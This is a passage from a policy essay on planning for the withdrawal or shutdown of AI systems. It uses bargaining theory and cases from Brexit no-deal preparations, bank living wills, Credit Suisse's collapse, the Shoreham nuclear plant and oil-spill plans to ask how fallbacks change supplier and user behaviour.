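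Attachment mattered even more in China, where new national rules led to the withdrawal of AI companions, chatbots with which people have continuing relationships. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines how users responded. They objected to officials treating their attachment as unhealthy dependency, and called the restrictions "one-size-fits-all" because similar measures seemed to apply to adults and minors, and to casual and long-term users. A replacement companion would not have solved the problem because it would have lacked the history users shared with the old one.

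These users supported some safeguards and were willing to accept constraints if they could keep their established companions. The study does not show that continued use was harmless, and people who take part in a public dispute may be more attached than the average user. Even so, they were asking for the kind of partial restriction that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. A service that has to close could give users notice and let them save their conversations first.

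### Advice to diversify and evidence of it

After the June suspension, executives speaking to TechTarget recommended the usual precautions of keeping an inventory of AI uses and a second model. The law firm Spencer Fane advised in-house lawyers to write clauses covering government-ordered suspensions. These would reduce fees as the interruption continued and provide help with moving to another model. The firm thought that promises by suppliers to demonstrate a substitute "may become standard".

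None of this shows that customers changed their behaviour. An executive who recommends using several models may sell software that makes switching easier, and a company that announces a multi-model strategy may still send nearly all of its work to the same supplier. One of the executives, Chris Willis of the data company Domo, said that companies had already been combining models, but mostly to control costs, so a contract with a second supplier signed in July 2026 is weak evidence of a reaction to the events of June.

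There is much less evidence of what people actually did. Italians searched for workarounds and some used them, one of Anthropic's customers went to court, and GPT-4o's users got their model back for a while. These were all attempts to regain the same system, and in Italy they began within days. None shows that customers reduced their dependence afterwards. Better evidence would be suppliers' billing records, or logs of which model handled each request, from several months before and after. It would be useful to compare companies that had connected their software to Fable 5 with similar companies that had not. If only the first group moved a lasting share of its work to another supplier, the suspension would be the likely cause.

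OpenAI's break with Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, could provide better data. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also develops AI, so OpenAI would otherwise be supplying a competitor. Programmers had been using OpenAI's models in Cursor for much longer than three days, and they had about 11 weeks to choose other models.

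Cursor's logs could show when programmers moved away from OpenAI's models. If many left in September, the announcement alone changed their behaviour, while a sudden move in November would mean that they waited for access to end. Cursor could change its default model in the meantime and move people who had never chosen one, so the most informative users would be those who had selected an OpenAI model by hand.

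## How an unused plan can change bargaining and investment

Even if the hospital from the earlier example never loses its referral tool, its plan for that event can change how the hospital and the supplier behave. Paying consultants to keep practising without the tool lowers the stopping cost. If the supplier knows about the practice sessions, it has more reason to believe the hospital would leave. While drawing up the plan, staff may discover that the booking office also depends on the tool, which no manager had realised. The consultant whom the plan authorises to stop the tool now has a reason to ask about its error rate. The money for practice may come from the budget for extending the tool to cardiology.

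Only the threat to leave depends on what the supplier knows. The other changes happen inside the hospital and would happen even if the plan were secret.

### An empty threat and a cheap fallback

A government uses an AI system from an outside supplier. Being careful costs the supplier 2, in units that could be hundreds of millions of dollars, and being careless costs it nothing. If the supplier is careless, tolerating it costs the government 5, while stopping the system would cost the government 8 and the supplier 6. The government announces that it will stop the system if the supplier is careless. The supplier ignores the announcement because stopping the system would cost the government more than tolerating the carelessness.

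The government then spends 1 on a fallback that cuts its loss from stopping to 3. It would now rather stop the system than put up with carelessness. The supplier would lose 6 if the system were stopped, and being careful costs it only 2, so it decides to be careful. The government never uses the fallback, but it is better off by 4 because it has lost only the 1 it spent.

If the supplier had stayed careless, the fallback would have saved the government only 1, because the government would still have paid 1 to build it and lost 3 by stopping. The other 3 of the government's gain comes from the change in the supplier's behaviour. A finance ministry that values fallbacks only by what they save in an emergency would miss three quarters of the government's gain. The supplier loses 2, so the two sides together gain 2.

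In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) explained that announcing a threat that would hurt the person making it has no effect unless that person can "rearrange or display his own incentives" to show that he would carry it out. For example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total. The bet helps him only if the seller knows about it and so sees that he must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

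The buyer's bet helps him by removing a choice, whereas a fallback adds one. Schelling's closest parallels to a fallback are in a footnote, where he describes a driver who is visibly insured against every loss. The driver has no reason to avoid a collision, so other drivers have to give way. Similarly, unions that pool their strike funds have less reason to avoid a strike. A fallback is a weaker commitment than the bet because the government can still change its mind, but this also makes it safer if the threat turns out to be a mistake.

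A small improvement in the fallback may have no effect. If it had cut the government's loss from 8 to 6, stopping would still have been worse than tolerating carelessness, and the supplier would have carried on as before. Bargaining theory has a similar result for *outside options*, meaning what each side could get by leaving. Suppose a customer and a supplier gain 10 a year from working together, and the customer could get 2 elsewhere. A traditional method gives the customer 6, which is that 2 plus half of the remaining 8. But if the two would otherwise split the 10 equally, the customer will not give up 5 to get 2, so the supplier can ignore the alternative. If the alternative is worth 7, the supplier has to offer 7. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the prediction that an outside option matters only if someone would actually take it, and found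 that this prediction performed well against the traditional method. A contract with a second AI supplier is therefore unlikely to get a customer a better price if the second model is too poor to use.

### Promises that become costly to keep

If the government promised to stop careless suppliers whatever the consequences, people would not believe it. The flood plain example in Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) shows why. A government that wants nobody to build on the plain announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, its best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build despite the announcement.

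Hospitals could treat an AI system in the same way. Suppose eight hospitals use it, and each one without a fallback adds 1 to the government's stopping cost. If four of them had complete fallbacks, the cost would fall from 8 to 4 and the threat to stop the system would work. But a hospital that expects the others to do nothing also expects the government to leave the system running, so it doesn't pay for a fallback either. A rule that no hospital may depend on the system without a fallback would address this, just as a law against building would keep houses off the flood plain.

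Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain from letting everyone use it freely. If inventors expect the government to allow this, they have less reason to invent. An AI supplier similarly relies on the government's promise to leave it alone if it is careful. A good fallback makes this promise harder to believe, because the government loses less by stopping the system on a false alarm or for political reasons. If the government stops even careful suppliers with probability *e*, care costs the supplier 2 + 6*e* and carelessness costs 6, so care is no longer worthwhile once *e* exceeds two thirds.

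Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) found that bargainers in a laboratory game took outside options too often, and that the results were no more efficient than when they had none. They attribute this to the bargainers' concern for fairness. A laboratory game is very different from a shutdown order, but an official who feels that a supplier has behaved badly might also stop its system when tolerating the problem would do less harm.

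### How the threat can fail

The table shows how the example changes when one of its assumptions fails. The government's losses include the 1 it spends on the fallback.

| Situation | What happens | Government's loss | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Supplier is careless; government tolerates it | 5 | 0 |
| Working fallback, known to the supplier | Supplier is careful | 1 | 2 |
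| Supplier does not know of the fallback | Supplier is careless; government stops the system | 4 | 6 |
| Fallback has an even chance of working | Supplier is careless; government tolerates it | 6 | 0 |
| Official would lose more by stopping | Supplier is careless; government tolerates it | 6 | 0 |
| Supplier spends 1 on deepening dependence | Supplier is careless; government tolerates it | 6 | 1 |

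Keeping the fallback secret hurts both sides, because the supplier would have chosen care if it had known, and the government has to use a fallback that could have stayed idle. The supplier does not need to be certain of a stop, since care is worthwhile for it once it puts the chance above one in three. The government can therefore disclose that a fallback exists and has passed a test, and withhold details that would help an attacker.

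An untested fallback may leave the government worse off than having none. If the fallback fails, the government loses the full 8 by stopping. With an even chance of success, the expected loss from stopping is 5.5, so the government tolerates the supplier's carelessness and has also wasted the 1 it put into the fallback. The threat to stop becomes believable again when the chance of success exceeds 60%. A bluff could also work if the supplier overestimates the fallback, but only until the supplier asks for the test results.

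The official who signs the shutdown order may not face the same losses as the government as a whole. Suppose she would lose 2 in blame for the disruption if she stopped the system, but only 1 if she left it running, because the harm would appear after she had changed jobs. She would leave it running, and a supplier that knew this would not worry about the fallback. Schelling points out that delegation can also strengthen a threat, if the agent's pay or reputation depends on carrying it out and someone else bears the further losses. A safety regulator whom ministers judge only on accidents might stop the system even without a fallback. The supplier would then have reason to be careful, but if it misjudged the regulator, the government would lose 8.

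The supplier can also respond by making itself harder to replace. In the last row of the table, it adds custom features, so the government would lose 6 instead of 3 if it stopped. Adding them costs the supplier 1, less than being careful would. In practice it might profit from them, since customers often want the features that tie them to a supplier. A fallback that was adequate when the government signed the contract can therefore become inadequate without anyone neglecting it. One answer is to require a fallback for each new use before it starts, as the hospital's two-week rule does.

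### Preparing to leave the EU without a deal

After the UK voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, its government spent years preparing to leave without an agreement if necessary ("no deal"), which would have brought sudden barriers to trade. According to the Institute for Government's *No-deal Brexit*, the government prepared for a no-deal exit on four successive dates between March 2019 and January 2020. The UK instead left with a withdrawal agreement on 31 January 2020 and reached a trade deal that December.

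Some politicians wanted the UK's preparations for a no-deal Brexit to influence the negotiations. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative MP who supported Brexit, said that showing the UK "could easily walk away would worry the EU" (PoliticsHome, *Furious Jacob Rees-Mogg fears Whitehall failing to plan for 'no deal'*). In 2018, Steve Baker, a former Brexit minister, asked the government to word its public notices to make the plans credible and strengthen its negotiating position. The minister responsible called this an excellent point (parliamentary record, Parallel Parliament). But the prime minister's spokesman described the same notices as sensible precautions and "absolutely nothing else" (PoliticsHome, *Former minister accuses Number 10 of withholding 'no deal' Brexit plans*).

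Philip Hammond, the chancellor, had resisted using the preparations as a signal. He told MPs in October 2017 that he had allocated £250 million but would not spend money earlier than necessary "just to make some demonstration point", according to the transcript of the Treasury Committee's *The Work of the Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2017). Waiting makes sense if the preparations are purely a precaution, because money spent on border facilities that prove unnecessary is not available for hospitals. But if they are meant as a threat, the purpose of spending is to make a demonstration, and waiting until the last moment gives the other side months to doubt the threat.

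Hammond also preferred projects that would be useful with or without a deal. In an interview with UK in a Changing Europe (UKICE, 2020), he gave extra customs capacity at ports as an example and dismissed the government's chartering of ferries as "pure gesture politics". He denied blocking no-deal spending. But Chris Grayling, then transport secretary, says that Hammond frustrated his efforts and that almost no one else in the cabinet was actively preparing, according to Civil Service World's *Brexit from the inside*. Port capacity was the better investment, but it was a weaker signal that the government was willing to leave without a deal, because a government that fully expected a deal would have built it too.

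Critics thought the UK's Brexit contingency plans exposed weakness. When the government stepped up its preparations in July 2018, Bloomberg's *It's Not Rationing* (2018) reported that details such as stockpiling medicines and blood showed how precarious the UK's position was. Zawya's *Brexit plan B is an exercise in UK humility* pointed out that the published notices repeatedly described problems only the EU could solve, such as the status of cross-border financial contracts. At home, the New Statesman reported derisive headlines and a poll in which 75% of respondents thought the government was negotiating badly. A government will find it harder to choose a fallback that voters fear.

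The plans could weaken the UK's position with Brussels only if EU officials learned something new from them. Martin Selmayr, a senior official at the European Commission, said the EU had followed the British preparations "very, very closely", had found them less advanced than its own, and could live with no deal (Buchan, 2019, *EU offered to delay Brexit for five years during secret talks*). If he meant it, the EU had reduced its own losses from no deal, just as the supplier in the example could reduce its losses from a stop by finding other customers. If a stop would cost that supplier only 1.5 instead of 6, it would accept the stop rather than pay 2 for care, however good the government's fallback was.

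Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, said in 2019 that Theresa May's team had never threatened no deal and that such a threat would not have impressed the EU. He later said that he had believed May's warnings about no deal but not those of her successor, Boris Johnson, according to The Independent's *Boris Johnson was bluffing with no-deal threat, says ex-EU negotiator Michel Barnier*. The two statements are compatible if May was warning that the talks might fail rather than threatening to end them. The number of officials working on Brexit peaked at 22,000 in October 2019, under Johnson, according to NDTV's *Britain Spent Over 4.4 Billion Pounds On Brexit Planning*. By Barnier's account, then, the threat was least believable when the preparations were largest. Johnson may have lacked the authority to carry it out, because Parliament had forced him to ask for a delay. But Barnier also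 had an interest in saying that pressure did not work.

The EU agreed to a revised deal in that same month, after insisting that it would not reopen the old one. The threat could explain this, but so could Johnson's acceptance of checks on goods crossing the Irish Sea, a concession May had resisted. EU papers from those months in which officials discussed British readiness and then recommended a concession would be much better evidence than the negotiators' public statements.

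The no-deal plan redirected money and staff, but nobody has shown that it won a concession. The National Audit Office's *The cost of EU Exit preparations* found that departments had spent at least £4.4 billion by the end of January 2020, including £1.9 billion on staff and £1.5 billion on work such as new systems and infrastructure. Most of this cannot be counted as an effect of the unused no-deal plan, because the total also covers preparations for leaving with a deal. A better figure comes from The Sunday Post's *Whitehall Brexit preparations cost £4.4bn, says spending watchdog*, which reports that the government earmarked £2 billion for no deal in 2019–20 but scaled this back as that outcome became less likely.

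The Brexit negotiations are only a rough guide to AI withdrawal. The UK could not leave the EU temporarily as a test, whereas an insurer can disconnect a model for a day and show its supplier the results. The UK also needed the EU to act to make no deal tolerable, so its fallback depended partly on the party it was threatening. An organisation has the same problem if its fallback is an older model from the same supplier. The EU also had to consider that some of its 27 remaining members might want similar terms. A supplier with thousands of customers has a comparable reason not to give in to one of them, but a supplier with one dominant government customer does not.

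### Whether the written plan matters

A rival view is that people learn from planning, and that the plan itself has little effect. The National Audit Office's *Learning for government from EU Exit preparations* (2020) sets out insights from those preparations, and so assumes that officials can use them elsewhere. On this view, the hospital benefits because its managers now know about the booking office, and they would still know if someone lost the plan.

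The two-party example partly supports this view. The supplier responds to a fallback that works, and a plan for one that nobody has built would leave the stopping cost at 8. But a written plan can also change the rules. The on-call consultant can stop the referral tool at night because the plan gives her the authority, whether or not she helped to write it. The two-week requirement also restricts managers who joined the hospital after the planning ended.

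In 2020, when the UK faced the end of its transition period without a trade deal, the government revived its 2019 traffic scheme for Kent and again planned to secure extra freight capacity for medicines. It is unclear from these no-deal preparations whether officials reused the old plans or simply remembered what to do.

A trial could separate the two explanations. Suppose 20 hospitals write their own plans for losing an AI tool, another 20 receive finished plans with the same two-week requirement, and a comparison group has no plan. If only the hospitals that wrote their own plans become slower to extend the tool, learning is the likely cause. If both groups with plans slow down equally, the requirement is probably responsible. Replacing the managers would provide a further test, because they would take their knowledge with them while the requirement stayed in place.

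The effect on suppliers needs a separate trial. All the hospitals could write and test plans, and a random half could send their test results to their suppliers. If those suppliers then corrected faults faster than the other hospitals' suppliers, the difference could not be explained by what hospital staff learned from planning, because both groups would have done the same planning.

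## What bank and nuclear rules show about mandatory plans

The hospital in the earlier example can drop the two-week requirement from its plan if money is short, and nobody outside the hospital will object. Large US banks and nuclear power companies have less freedom. A nuclear plant may not run at full power until regulators accept its emergency plan, and regulators can restrict a bank if they reject its plan for its own failure. Nuclear companies have worked under such a rule since 1980 and banks since 2012, which is long enough to see whether an enforceable plan changes conduct.

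### How US regulators judge a living will

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued large banks because they feared that one collapse would cause others. Investors who expect another rescue will fund a large bank cheaply, and the bank can then take more risk at the public's expense, a form of moral hazard. A government can promise not to rescue anyone, but people will doubt it, just as they doubt a promise not to protect houses built on a flood plain.

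The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make the promise believable by limiting the damage a failure would do. It required every bank with more than $50 billion in assets, a threshold Congress later raised, to submit a *resolution plan*, or living will. In the plan, the bank identifies the operations the economy can't do without and the subsidiaries that carry them out. It also explains which businesses it would sell, close or keep running if it went bankrupt. The largest banks filed first, in July 2012, and the others followed in 2013.

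The Federal Reserve judges the plans together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and handles failed banks. If both find a plan "not credible", the bank gets a deadline to fix it. If it misses the deadline, the agencies can make it hold more capital or cash, or limit its growth and activities. If the faults remain two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

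In August 2014, the FDIC found the plans of eleven large banks not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join the formal finding, so the banks faced no penalties, although the campaign group Better Markets, in *Breathing Life Into Living Wills*, describes regulators as rejecting all eleven plans. The two agencies agreed on what the banks had to improve, including their complicated structures and contracts that trading partners could end as soon as a bank failed.

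In April 2016 the agencies went further and jointly rejected the plans of five banks: JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, according to *Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal, 2016). The five had until 1 October to correct their plans. The agencies disagreed on two others. Only the FDIC faulted Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve faulted Morgan Stanley's, according to American Banker's *Megabanks bomb living will tests only Citi passes*. All eight banks that had filed, including Citigroup, also had to publish part of their follow-up submissions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016).

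American Banker lists three kinds of fault. The first is liquidity, or having cash where it is needed. A bank that holds $60 billion in cash and needs only $50 billion can still run short if $20 billion is in a foreign subsidiary whose regulator will not release it. The second is shared services. If one subsidiary runs the computers for all the others, its bankruptcy could stop them too. The third is governance, which includes the triggers for directors to move cash or file for bankruptcy. Each fault has a parallel in planning for the loss of an AI system, where a fallback may be out of reach, depend on the same supplier or start too late.

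Four of the five banks corrected their plans in time. Wells Fargo did not, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank submitted a better plan. This is good evidence that the penalty made Wells Fargo improve its plan, because the agencies had named the faults and the bank corrected them within months. It is weaker evidence that the bank could have failed safely, because nobody has tested that.

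A living will also gives a bank reason to become easier to take apart, though not necessarily to shrink. Eighteen large banks agreed in 2014 to new terms for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) that would stop their trading partners from cancelling immediately if a bank failed. The banks also reduced their number of subsidiaries and moved cash closer to those that would need it. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2018) notes that most large firms had grown in dollar terms since the Act.

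### What living wills did to the cost of capital

If living wills make rescues less likely, investors should demand a higher return for funding large banks. Cetorelli and Traina (2018) tested this in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper. They followed 159 banks from 2009 to 2016, 23 of which had to write living wills.

Cetorelli and Traina calculated each bank's cost of capital by combining what it paid for deposits, other debt and equity (the shareholders' money). The costs of deposits and debt were simple to find because banks report the interest they pay. Shareholders receive no fixed interest, so Cetorelli and Traina used analysts' profit forecasts to calculate the return that would justify the share price.

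They then used synthetic control. Since no ordinary bank resembles JPMorgan, this method builds an artificial comparison from several banks without living wills, weighted so that their average cost of capital matches the large bank's before the rule. If the two costs diverge after the large bank files its first plan, researchers attribute the gap to the rule.

The gap averaged 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of the banks' total funding costs. Cetorelli and Traina interpret this as the loss of a subsidy that banks had received from the expectation of a rescue, worth about $42 billion a year across the 23 banks. Two other results support this interpretation, as the increase was larger at banks whose failure would have done more damage, and the cost of deposits did not change measurably, as expected when the government already insures most depositors.

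The estimates behind the average vary widely. The estimate was 76 basis points for Citigroup and 88 for Discover Financial, but 9 for Wells Fargo, the one bank that regulators penalised. The median was 12, and four banks account for more than half of the sum of the 23 estimates. Still, 20 of the 23 banks showed some increase, so the outliers affect the size of the average increase more than whether there is one.

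It is less certain that the increase reflects a lost subsidy. The return that shareholders demanded rose by about 80 basis points, but equity provided only about 11% of the banks' funding, so this explains around 9 of the 22 basis points. Much of the rest may come from a change in the banks' funding. By the end of the period, the banks with living wills had reduced their leverage, or reliance on borrowed money, by about 1.5% compared with the others. Equity cost them about 10% a year and debt about 1%, so replacing that much debt with equity would add roughly 12 basis points even if no investor had changed their mind about rescues. This rough calculation, based on averages, suggests that about half the increase could reflect safer funding instead of a smaller subsidy.

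Safer funding would still be a change in conduct, but living wills may not have caused it. Large banks also faced new capital and liquidity rules and stress tests in those years. Cetorelli and Traina rely partly on differences in when banks filed their first plans, but all filed within 18 months, and size determined the order. The comparison banks were also much smaller, with an average stock market value of about $9 billion even after weighting, against $41 billion for the banks with living wills.

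Other research is divided. Cetorelli and Traina cite a 2016 study by Acharya, Anginer and Warburton that found no change in the interest premium on large banks' bonds around the time Dodd-Frank passed. The banks had not yet written any plans, so the plans could still have had an effect later. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, a later study by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, found that after 2008 investors thought the largest US banks were much less likely to be rescued and charged them more for debt. This supports the idea that the subsidy shrank, but the study covers all the reforms of the period and can't isolate the effect of living wills.

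### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's collapse gave regulators their first chance to use such a plan on one of the world's most important banks. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had written a plan for the bank's failure and assessed the bank's own preparations every year. Credit Suisse received full marks for its resolution planning only months before it collapsed, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

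The bank had lost its customers' trust after years of scandals and losses. In early October 2022 they withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, and in March 2023, after several American banks had failed, they began withdrawing money again. By Sunday 19 March the authorities had to act, and they chose to help its rival UBS buy the bank rather than carry out the plan or nationalise it.

The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the body that coordinates international financial rules, describes a plan that was ready to use. Shareholders would have lost everything. Holders of *bail-in bonds*, which authorities can turn into shares when a bank fails, would have become the bank's new owners. The bank would have reopened on Monday under new management, with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-adjusted assets. Foreign regulators had seen the draft documents and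 said they would support the plan.

Credit Suisse had enough capital. The bail-in would have added a large cushion against losses but given customers no obvious reason to return. FINMA doubted that it would restore confidence quickly, whereas a takeover by a stronger bank made it clear to customers who would look after their money.

The Swiss central bank and finance ministry also feared that converting the bonds in such a nervous market could start a global crisis. The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a review for the finance ministry, reports that most of the foreign officials and private institutions interviewed for it considered this risk much less serious. Nobody can now establish which view was right. The two groups disagreed about the stopping cost in the stopping rule, and the people who had to sign the order gave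 the higher estimate.

The conversion also carried a legal risk, because some of the bail-in bonds belonged to American investors and US law would have treated it as a sale of new shares. Such a sale must be registered, which takes longer than a weekend, or qualify for an exemption, which the US securities regulator does not confirm in advance. FINMA was reasonably confident that the exemption would apply. But the takeover also needed unusual legal steps, including an emergency decree that removed the shareholders' right to vote on it.

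The expert group suspects that the Swiss plan was too rigid. It relied on converting the bonds immediately while the bank stayed open. Moving the business into a temporary company, as American plans do, might have given officials more time to deal with the legal risks or find buyers. Officials preferred to sell the whole bank, but they had not planned for a sale as part of a resolution because of the bank's size and complexity.

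The planning still helped. According to the Financial Stability Board, it had simplified Credit Suisse's structure and made its accounts quicker to value. FINMA cut the time it needed to prepare a resolution from 7–10 days to five. Officials had also been drafting a law to let the central bank lend to a failing bank with a government guarantee, so they could introduce this support by decree over the weekend and use it for the takeover. Passing the law earlier would have made the decree unnecessary. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) criticises the government for its slowness, since the Financial Stability Board had recommended such a backstop in 2016 and both FINMA and the central bank had wanted one by 2018.

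The plan may also have influenced the price UBS paid for Credit Suisse. FINMA says it would have carried out the resolution if the merger talks had failed, which would have left Credit Suisse's shareholders with nothing. That gave them good reason to accept 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares, but they never got a vote, and the reviews do not show that the plan affected the price. UBS had less to fear from a resolution, so the plan put less pressure on it to offer good terms.

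The Financial Stability Board concludes that the episode shows the international framework is sound, because the Swiss had a workable alternative. The Board helped design that framework, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The expert group leaves open whether the plan would have worked. Choosing the easier solution once can also make the next plan less credible. The group heard that some foreign regulators were less confident afterwards that Switzerland would carry out a plan for UBS. Their doubt matters more now, because no other large Swiss bank could buy UBS, and the bail-in would involve about 100 billion francs of bonds instead of 57 billion.

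The record from before the crisis is discouraging too. FINMA (2023) reports that it demanded action on 382 points after inspecting Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. The parliamentary inquiry found that FINMA repeated some demands for years and very rarely turned them into formal rulings. FINMA could not order the bank to reorganise so that its failure would be easier to manage. Until 2023 it could only reward progress by lowering some requirements, and could not raise them if the plan was poor. By contrast, American regulators could penalise Wells Fargo within eight months of rejecting its plan.

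FINMA also admits that some measures it had approved in Credit Suisse's *recovery plan*, the plan for how the bank would save itself before the authorities stepped in, could not be carried out as intended. Outside reviewers can check whether a bank has named a business to sell, but they may not discover that nobody will buy it in a crisis.

### The county that refused to plan

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows what can happen when a mandatory plan needs cooperation from someone other than the regulator. The Long Island Lighting Company began building the plant in the 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules. Before a plant could run at full power, the commission had to find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiation emergency. That finding required an emergency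 plan for the area within about ten miles of the plant, where local officials would normally close roads, run shelters and tell people when to leave.

Suffolk County, where the plant stood, began working on a plan and commissioned studies of how an evacuation would go. Long Island is narrow, so people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland. Many people who had not been told to leave would probably have left too. At Three Mile Island, officials had advised a few thousand pregnant women and young children to go, and more than 100,000 people left.

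In February 1983, the county legislature decided that no plan could protect residents and that the county would not adopt or help carry out any plan. The state's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the decision. It challenged both parts of the commission's test, because the county's studies suggested that protective measures could not work, and its refusal made it doubtful that anyone would carry them out.

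The company wrote its own plan, under which its employees would direct traffic and advise the public. State courts ruled that it had no authority to do this, because those powers belonged to the government. The plant was nearly finished and had cost more than $5 billion, but it could run only at very low power for tests. At an assumed interest rate of 10%, each year of waiting would have cost the company another $500 million.

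The federal government then weakened the county's veto. In 1987, the commission began to accept plans written by power companies alone, assuming that local officials would do their best in a real emergency whatever they had said beforehand. That is plausible, since a county would hardly abandon its residents, but police who have refused to rehearse an evacuation will probably carry it out badly.

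The commission granted Shoreham a full licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant in return for financial help that included higher electricity prices. It sold Shoreham to a state agency for one dollar, and the plant never operated commercially. Customers paid for much of the plant through their bills.

The planning rule was only one of the reasons Shoreham closed. The plant had cost many times its original budget, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had increased public fear, and the company needed the state's approval to raise prices. Part of the emergency zone for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was in Massachusetts, whose governor also refused to take part in planning. Seabrook faced a long delay and its main owner went bankrupt, but the plant opened in 1990. New Hampshire supported the plant, and Massachusetts did not control its owner's prices.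 The two cases suggest that a refusal could delay a plant for years, but could stop it for good only when combined with other leverage.

Suffolk County's refusal forced everyone to examine an assumption that might have gone unquestioned if the county had cooperated. Refusing also cost the county relatively little at first, while the company paid for the delay. A party in that position may reject an adequate plan because it wants to stop the project for other reasons. Opponents of nuclear power had such reasons, and the commission changed its rule partly to prevent local governments from blocking licences in this way.

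### Making an AI shutdown plan binding

These cases suggest that a mandatory plan is more likely to change conduct if the reviewer can impose a penalty that matters and will review the plan again after the first attempt. The FDIC's 2014 finding carried no penalty, and two years later regulators were still objecting to how banks shared services. The 2016 joint rejections set a deadline, and four of the five banks met it. FINMA reviewed Credit Suisse every year, but the bank could ignore many of its demands. A party that can refuse adds a different kind of check, because it may know local conditions, such as the roads or a hospital's night staffing, better than the regulator does.

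An AI rule that copied the bank process would be too slow. Wells Fargo filed its rejected plan in July 2015, and the regulators cleared its revised one in April 2017, 21 months later. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Regulators could instead approve the parts of a plan that change less often, such as who may order a stop and which customers need warning first, and ask for a short update with each new model. They would need to examine the fallback again whenever a new model took on work the old one could not do.

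Harm from AI is also harder to measure. A bank can estimate how much cash it would need in its final week, and nuclear planners can estimate radiation doses and the time it takes to drive ten miles. There is no agreed unit for the harm that a misbehaving AI model might do, so a regulator who calls a plan inadequate may struggle to explain how much better it has to be. It would be easier to set standards for stopping a model, such as how many minutes it takes to disconnect an agent, or how many hospitals can work for two weeks without the model.

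A local veto would also have less force against an AI developer than it had against the Shoreham nuclear plant, which could not move away from Suffolk County. A developer can serve the county's hospitals from a data centre in another country, and if one hospital refuses to take part in a shutdown plan, the developer loses only one customer. A health regulator would have more influence if it barred all hospitals from using a model without a tested fallback, but an unrealistic standard could keep a useful model out of hospitals for years.

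Contingency plans for AI are easier to test than those for banks or nuclear plants, because organisations can practise working without a model. AI regulators could require a real test, such as switching some customers to a fallback for an hour. Bank regulators have to rely mostly on documents and simulations, since they can't put JPMorgan into bankruptcy to see whether its plan works, and nobody can empty half of Long Island to test a nuclear evacuation plan.

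## How plans can reassure falsely or encourage risk

When nobody can test a plan, regulators have to judge it by reading it, and a plan that reads well may not work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans *fantasy documents* and argues that managers use them to persuade the public that experts have a danger under control when nobody could control it. His cases include evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident (the problem that kept Shoreham closed) and the US Postal Service's plan for carrying on after a nuclear war. According to *Mauro F. Guillén's review* (2001) of the book, members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read the letters.

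A plan can do harm before any emergency in three ways. It can give false assurance, a working fallback can lead its owner to take less care, and people who know what will trigger the plan may act before the trigger is reached.

### What the oil companies said they could clean up

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The industry had said it could clean up a spill of 8.4 million gallons in two months. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) revisits the industry's figures. Of every 4,000 barrels, planners expected 400 to evaporate or weather away, 1,000 to disperse, and 1,000 to be collected by skimming boats. The other 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. Boats and shore crews would together recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5%. Clarke would count 20% recovery as a success,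 and he says nobody had ever achieved that on open water.

He traces the figures to plans for small spills in relatively closed waters, where a clean-up can work. The planners applied the same assumptions, almost unchanged, to a huge spill. Guillén describes power companies doing something similar when they based their nuclear accident plans on plans for storms and floods, which they had often dealt with successfully.

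During the Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke wrote that he suspected BP and its partners had assumed shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he did not yet have definitive details. BP's plan for the Gulf does seem to have borrowed from a plan for somewhere else, since it listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals at risk. BP could also have learned from a well in the Gulf that blew out in 1979 and leaked for nearly ten months after the device meant to seal it failed.

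A plan like this can affect decisions long before a spill. Suppose an official allows tankers into a bay as long as the expected harm is no more than 1 unit a year, and a large spill would cause 100 units of harm if nobody recovered any oil. If she believes that crews will recover 62.5% of it, she expects a spill to cause 37.5 units of harm and will accept a spill risk of up to 2.7% a year. If crews would recover only 10%, the harm would be 90 units and she should accept a risk of no more than 1.1%, less than half of what she allows.

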